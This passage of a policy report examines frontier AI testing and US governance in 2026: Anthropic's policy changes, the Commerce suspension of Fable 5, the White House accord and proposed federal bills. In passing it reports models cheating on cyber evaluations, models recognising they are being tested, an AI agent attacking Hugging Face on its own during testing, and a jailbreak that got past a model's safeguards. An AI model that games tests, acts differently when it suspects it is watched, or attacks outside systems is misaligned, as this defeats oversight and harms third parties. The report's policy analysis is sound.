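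Test awareness most undermines tests of how a model tends to behave. It matters less when a model passes a test of ability, because a model that breaks into a network can do so whether or not it suspects a test. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may not have tried its hardest. But a pass may also come from cheating, which AISI found in all its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read the records of a run to find out whether the model solved the task or got round it.

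### From ability to likelihood of harm

A model's score in a test also leaves out most of what determines how much harm it will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can break into 80 per cent of networks like Zero Energy when nobody is defending them. A thousand criminal groups each want to use it against one such network. The developer's safeguards stop 95 per cent of the groups, and security teams stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is:

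1,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4

If the safeguards stop only half the groups, the number rises to 40, although the model's test score hasn't changed. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But that figure is a share of test requests, so it doesn't show how often safeguards would stop a determined attacker who keeps trying.

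The NCSC made the same distinction after AISI's test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He expected open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027. Developers of open-weight models can't cut off attackers who have already downloaded the weights.

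### The lack of agreed standards

Two competent testers can reach different conclusions about the same model because they made different choices, such as how much computing power to allow. AISI has found that raising the usual limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. In the Zero Energy test, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost $429 or more. A tester who stopped every run at $200 would have missed at least half of the successes and might have reported that the model was much less dangerous.

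Thresholds also differ between companies. "Critical", for example, is OpenAI's own term and does not apply at other companies. There is no standard baseline for measuring how fast AI is speeding up research. METR compared Anthropic's progress with 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to 2018 to 2024. When AISI and its foreign counterparts met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation, they still listed open questions. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in February that reliable testing before release had become harder, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

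### What a law could require now

Cyber testing is probably the part of the practice most ready for legislation. Developers, AISI and private firms all do it, and on GPT-6 Astra their results broadly agreed. A law could require developers to test each frontier model before release with safeguards off, realistic tools and enough computing power, and to test the safeguards separately. It could also require every report to state the conditions that most affect the result:

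- the version of the model and the tools it had;
- the number of runs and the spending limit for each;
- which defences and safeguards were on or off;
- any errors in the setup;
- how often the model suspected a test.

Testers already record most of this, so the requirement would cost little, and readers could then compare results from different companies.

Regular risk reports that cover a company's internal models are also feasible, because Anthropic publishes them. METR's review suggests that an outside reviewer should see the private version too, since the public one was more reassuring. A law could give that reviewer the right METR negotiated, to say what the company redacted and whether it mattered. The arrangement is less certain to work at a company that resents it. METR relied on interviews and on data that Anthropic selected or helped it find, and an unwilling developer could answer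 every request truthfully and still reveal very little.

Legislators should not name a particular test in a statute, because a test can become too easy sooner than expected, and a regulator or standards body can replace it more quickly than a legislature can. AISI expected its Zero Energy test to remain difficult for much longer than it did, but two models beat it the first time AISI tried them.

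There is also no sound basis yet for a pass mark on tests of how models tend to behave. A law might, for example, allow a model's release if it heeded warnings in 90 per cent of its tests. With gaps as large as those Hsu and Arnesen found, a model that behaved well in real use could fail, and a dangerous one that had correctly guessed the purpose of the test could pass.

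## Voluntary testing and pledges in the United States in 2026

While the first state laws were taking effect, federal policy still depended on what developers agreed to do. In 2026 the leading companies let the government test more of their models and signed new pledges, but Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise. In June the government used a law meant for exports to force Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

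### Anthropic stops promising to pause

On 24 February, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This version dropped the company's earlier commitment to hold a model back if safeguards weren't good enough for the model's abilities. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

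Anthropic explained the change by comparing the policy's results with its hopes in 2023. It had expected other companies to copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also believes these frameworks informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. That mostly failed, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Karnofsky had hoped in 2024 that companies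 would discover which tests were affordable and informative, but after two years of trying there was still no decisive test in biology.

Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that no company could yet protect its model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

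Anthropic's main argument in the policy was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The argument is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described, with the added assumption that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself.

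*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* compares the company's old and new policies. Williams and Freund wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but the views are their own.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't adequate | Anthropic pauses, with an exception for competition | Anthropic may proceed and must explain its reasons |
| Starting point for future safeguards | High, and lower if rivals don't match them | Lower, and higher if rivals match them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
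| Protecting weights from hostile states | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A model that can compress two years of progress into one |

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later gave it qualified support. If Anthropic had kept the old policy and failed to build the safeguards in time, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used its exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its model added. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly. They also welcomed the new risk reports and a public list of safety goals, although Anthropic doesn't treat the goals as binding.

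Williams and Freund's support had limits, because Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic had redacted it significantly and the model was extremely capable. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request such reviews too. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argued that if only collective action could solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

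Other critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. But the old exception was narrower than that reply suggests. It applied when a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to pass a threshold without such safeguards.

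The same post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but still wanted Anthropic held to account. Employees and critics had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, so withdrawing it did some harm even if making it was a mistake.

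In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation claims more broadly that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, but it gives no examples. Anthropic's case is clear. SaferAI found that Google DeepMind had removed details from its framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The claim is fair if it means that all three loosened their written commitments. But the changes differ greatly in importance, and they don't show that any of the companies released a model it had promised to withhold.

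### Claude Mythos and testing by agreement

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Before letting its staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. In early April it announced that it had given roughly 50 outside organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By June, when Anthropic added about 150 more, the original organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

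This release was more cautious than any the company had made under its old policy, but the new policy didn't require it, as Anthropic stated in the model's system card. Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because of its cyber abilities, and version 3.0 of the policy had dropped the earlier references to cyber operations, which were never a formal threshold. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, saw the decision as a reminder that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

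Anthropic may also have missed one of the new policy's deadlines within weeks. The policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* points out that some partners had used Mythos for several weeks before the discussion appeared on 7 April. Anthropic could answer that giving a few partners access isn't public deployment, because the policy doesn't define the term. SB 53 might not settle the matter, since Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can thus make promises outside the document that prosecutors can enforce, and nobody can hold it to them.

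Government testing also expanded on 5 May, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in August 2024 and since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. All five developers let CAISI test models before and after release. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

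Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets its staff measure what a model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or attacks that they couldn't share with a private evaluator. But CAISI can't stop a release, and Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Hatheway also questions CAISI's independence, because CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government.

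### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design within 60 days a voluntary procedure through which developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together, receive it. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

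The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Testing abilities avoids a weakness of the state laws, whose thresholds depend on training computation and miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But outsiders can't see the test, and a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology wouldn't qualify.

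The order also states that the procedure does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence.

### How the government took two models out of use

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

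The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account.

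Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June, Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

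Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal bases for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Commerce can impose this requirement through a private letter to a single company, without first publishing a rule.

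Applying these powers to the use of an AI model was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to extend Commerce's authority to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that authority. A concern about foreign military intelligence also doesn't easily justify banning every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

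Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. The order's terms barred a Canadian accountant from using Fable 5 to write a letter but allowed an American criminal to try the bypass. The order stopped the criminal only because Anthropic shut the models down completely.

A statute could have required officials to state the danger, apply a published standard, hear the developer's reply and explain what would end the ban. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and other developers couldn't tell which weaknesses would bring the same treatment. The secrecy also raised suspicion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that some observers wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. It also argues that without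 wider safety rules, Commerce may have had no option except a private, one-off order.

The best defence of what Commerce did is that it may have needed to act quickly. If the bypass had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, a few weeks of hearings could have given attackers time to use them. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could satisfy both concerns by allowing an immediate suspension for a few days and requiring evidence and a hearing to extend it.

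OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began with about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally in July but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The request had no publicly known legal force, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its newest models overnight. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the two episodes together as a de facto licensing scheme.

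The June dispute also led to new voluntary commitments. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, share information about serious misuse, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind when they had to decide about Fable 5. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that only reproduced what older models could do would score low on the first measure.

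### The Hugging Face incident and the White House accord

In June the government was worried about people misusing a model, and its order that month encourages government evaluations shortly before release. In July an OpenAI agent, acting on its own, attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing. An evaluation shortly before release could have come too late to prevent the attack.

By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four similar cases and Meta had disclosed one, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

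That same day, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker NVIDIA. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
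2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This division closely resembles the one in the EU's code of practice. The accord also goes beyond the earlier frameworks of OpenAI and Meta, which did not commit them to internal audits. But it has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). The developer of Heron could choose its own auditor and ask it to check only whether staff had followed the company's plan. The auditor might then never examine the missing cyber tests.

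The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Among its signatories, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump was not serious about the risks.

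### The Paris Call and Anthropic's delay

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, whereas companies in Seoul two years earlier had promised to set their own limits by a fixed date. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord in September, didn't sign in Paris, and neither did the United States or China.

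Anthropic then went further on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. The wait addresses the acceleration that METR had just measured.

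Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had therefore held back though no rule required it. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks is a weak test of whether it would. The company continues smaller-scale research and decides for itself when its security and filters are good enough to resume.

### Preparation for law, or a substitute

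By December, Congress was debating several bills but had not yet required developers to assess risks, so the pledges were serving as a temporary substitute. They may not have caused the delay, since Trump opposed new AI rules before he signed the accord and might still have opposed them if the industry had refused to sign. Sacks's reaction is better evidence than the delay for the view that pledges replace law, because he was advising the president and treated a promise as the solution before anyone could check whether the companies had kept it.

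Some of the year's voluntary work could support a future law. CAISI gained experience testing unreleased models with weakened safeguards, and a jailbreak scale, once finished, could help an agency decide when to suspend a model. Both the testing and the scale depend on companies continuing to cooperate, which a statute could require.

The argument that voluntary commitments are precursors to law fits outside audits less well, because the law came first. Illinois made these audits compulsory in July and set rules on the auditor's financial independence and expertise. The companies pledged to accept outside auditors in September, but their pledge was weaker because it included no such rules.

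## Proposals for a federal duty in the United States

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed several ways to turn such pledges into federal law. Most would require outside review of the most capable models or of their developers' precautions. The proposals differ most on what should happen if the review is unfavorable. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed any of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

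On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety rules for frontier models with provisions on research, cybersecurity and schools. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), as many as eight House committees would have had a say in the draft, so the sponsors divided it into separate bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

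The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write detailed rules, receive reports and license IVOs. It would sort developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers would also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
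| Large | A frontier developer that, over the past three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer that, over the past three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain an IVO to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

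Most of the duties in the first two tiers resemble those in California's SB 53, which itself drew on company practice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from the Californian law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

The federal bill would be stricter than California's law in two ways. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, whereas California has to accept a thin framework if it covers the required subjects. Bullock cites xAI's as an example. The bill would also make developers report stolen model weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had 72 hours to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, if the models exceeded the computing threshold.

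The yearly auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. It would therefore catch the shortened red-teaming of the imaginary model Heron. An IVO would judge whether the precautions were good enough. It could also object that the framework omitted cyberattacks and that the testers lacked the tools customers would have.

The IVO could read unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and it would cover models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether they were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new evidence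 overturned a favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO must consider how likely and how large each would be. The Act defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do.

This would make companies do something new, since none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored set a limit that combined likelihood and severity. The test also includes a model's benefits. A flat limit on risk might keep a model off the market even if the model would probably save far more lives than it endangered.

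But the test sets no ceiling on danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected yearly loss is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes easily, and would still pass if the chance of disaster were 4 per cent. A more useful model may lawfully be more dangerous, so if the model's benefits rose to $200 billion, it could pass with a 19 per cent chance of disaster.

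A company could also pass without taking every worthwhile precaution. In the first example, a $100 million filter that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected losses a year. The model passes without it, so the IVO would have little basis for calling the filter necessary.

The bill treats risks and benefits differently when comparing them. A model's help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if that help isn't publicly available, which excludes some harm that people could do without the model. The bill has no matching rule for benefits, so a company could try to count everything customers gain from its model, including what a rival's model would have given them.

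The IVO also looks at one developer at a time. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 per cent

All ten could still pass.

The bill also does not specify how to put a value on lives or whose benefits count. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes a drug usually gets both. Customers and shareholders may get most of the benefits of a frontier model while other people share the risk. The Under Secretary could settle some of these questions by regulation or when approving the methods of organisations that apply to become IVOs.

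### What follows a bad assessment

A developer that failed the test wouldn't automatically have to stop. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing to retain an IVO, denying it access, ignoring its report or misrepresenting the response, but none for inadequate precautions. Heron's developer could propose minor changes, receive the IVO's opinion that they were not enough, publish the findings and keep selling the model. Bullock criticised the June draft for a similar gap.

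The IVO would at least have a reason to report problems. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. The developer could also lose customers after an unfavourable report, and if it ignored a warning, that would help anyone who later sued.

The government could stop a model only in an emergency. If an IVO finds that a failing model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and could also act without a referral. The process would have four steps:

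1. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must justify the order there and rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for up to 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it only after making a new finding.
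4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This process would have supplied much of what was missing when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June. Every order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restrictions. No official, including the president, could use any other process to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as ordinary export control, might still avoid this process.

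The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is ambiguous. Read literally, it covers any model that poses a material risk of catastrophe today, however distant the disaster itself, so Commerce could stop many models that fail the IVO's assessment. A court might instead require the disaster to be close, in which case an inadequately protected model could stay on sale for years.

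The computing threshold is a more serious weakness. The Under Secretary could raise it above 10^26 operations but not lower it, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models already fall below that level. If Fable 5 was one of them, neither the emergency power nor the company's new protections would have applied in June. An emergency order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, but the government would have to restrict the first model before this could happen.

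### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Ten months before the FRONTIER Act, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the government do the testing itself. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to join and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

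The testers would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the model's developers, and serious damage to civil liberties or labour markets. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to a developer's instructions, so a chatbot that ignores a formatting rule might qualify. The department would have to narrow this definition before its estimates were of much use.

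The bill's ban applies only to companies that don't comply with the programme, so a company that complied could release its model even after terrible test results. The department would give the company a formal report and, within 360 days of the law's enactment, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

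This approach suits a field that lacks agreed limits, since officials would gather evidence before choosing any. But a company could lawfully release a model that officials knew to be dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a supportive review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The review objects that companies wouldn't have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally. The bill may allow somewhat more disclosure than that, because a company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start training. Officials can then request information, though they would have to know what to ask for.

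### Anthropic's framework, draft bill and November outline

On 2 June, OpenAI proposed that the government evaluate frontier models but not have the power to block them. Anthropic made its first detailed proposal on 10 June. The Institute for Security and Technology drew a sharp contrast between the two companies' positions.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report separately on each release that was markedly more capable or less well protected.

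An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's best models and publish a review of whether the company's reasoning was sound and its redactions were appropriate. METR had already done much of this for Anthropic, so Anthropic was proposing to make its own voluntary practice compulsory for its competitors.

Anthropic left open how the government should block a dangerous model. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first, or bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

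In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing legislators a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

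Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, and court approval was one of the framework's options. But "imminent" risk is a much higher bar than "significant" risk. A model with a 5 per cent chance of helping to cause an epidemic within three years poses a significant risk, though perhaps not an imminent one. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic had said in June that Congress shouldn't do this without a rigorous federal law. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which Commerce can act without first going to a judge.

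On 30 November, Amodei asked for considerably more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe the five rules in the outline:

- companies must assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- government agencies or licensed third parties must test models, and the government can block unsafe ones;
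- independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors;
- if a model's abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't kept up, the government can block its training or use.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in laws that concentrate on release, and the first rule would fill it. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but doesn't require a separate assessment before each training run.

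The waiting period would delay development by less than its full length. Suppose that building the next model takes 12 months with the old model's help and six with the new one's. During a three-month wait, the company keeps working with the old model and finishes a quarter of the job. It then does the rest in 4.5 months with the new model, for a total of 7.5 months, six weeks longer than without the wait. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI therefore objects that the outline would still let AI progress speed up dramatically.

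Bullock agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. According to Bullock, the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and it contained none of the proposals. Amodei has promised to make passing such rules a top priority, so the company's lobbying in the new Congress will test that promise.

### A duty of care, and rules for agents

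Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are revising an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that drafts of the revised bill would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

This could amount to a duty of care, which usually means that a company must take reasonable precautions and a court decides whether it did. The precautions it requires can change as testing methods improve, without a new law. If other developers routinely gave their testers web search, for example, a court could fault Heron's developer for not doing so. But the court would normally rule after the harm, and even the largest developer couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

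Other House members have proposed narrower duties. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask NIST to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents. The guidelines would cover how organisations track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut those systems down. Both bills could support a risk assessment, but they would not require developers to judge whether a model was safe enough to release.

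| Proposal | What is assessed | When | Standard | Who judges | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | At release; IVO reports at least every six months | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer, then an IVO for the very largest | Publication; suspension if the risk is imminent |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Likelihood of a wide range of incidents | Developers must take part before release | None yet | The Energy Department | A report to the company; release still allowed |
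| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Four named risks | At major releases and every six months | No significant risk of catastrophe | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Options include fines and a ban on new releases |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | Periodically | No imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Commerce can ask a judge to halt the model |
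| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Risks from training, internal use and release | Before each of these | Safeguards keep pace with abilities; limits not yet set | Agencies or licensed third parties | The government can block training or use |

### The dispute over state laws

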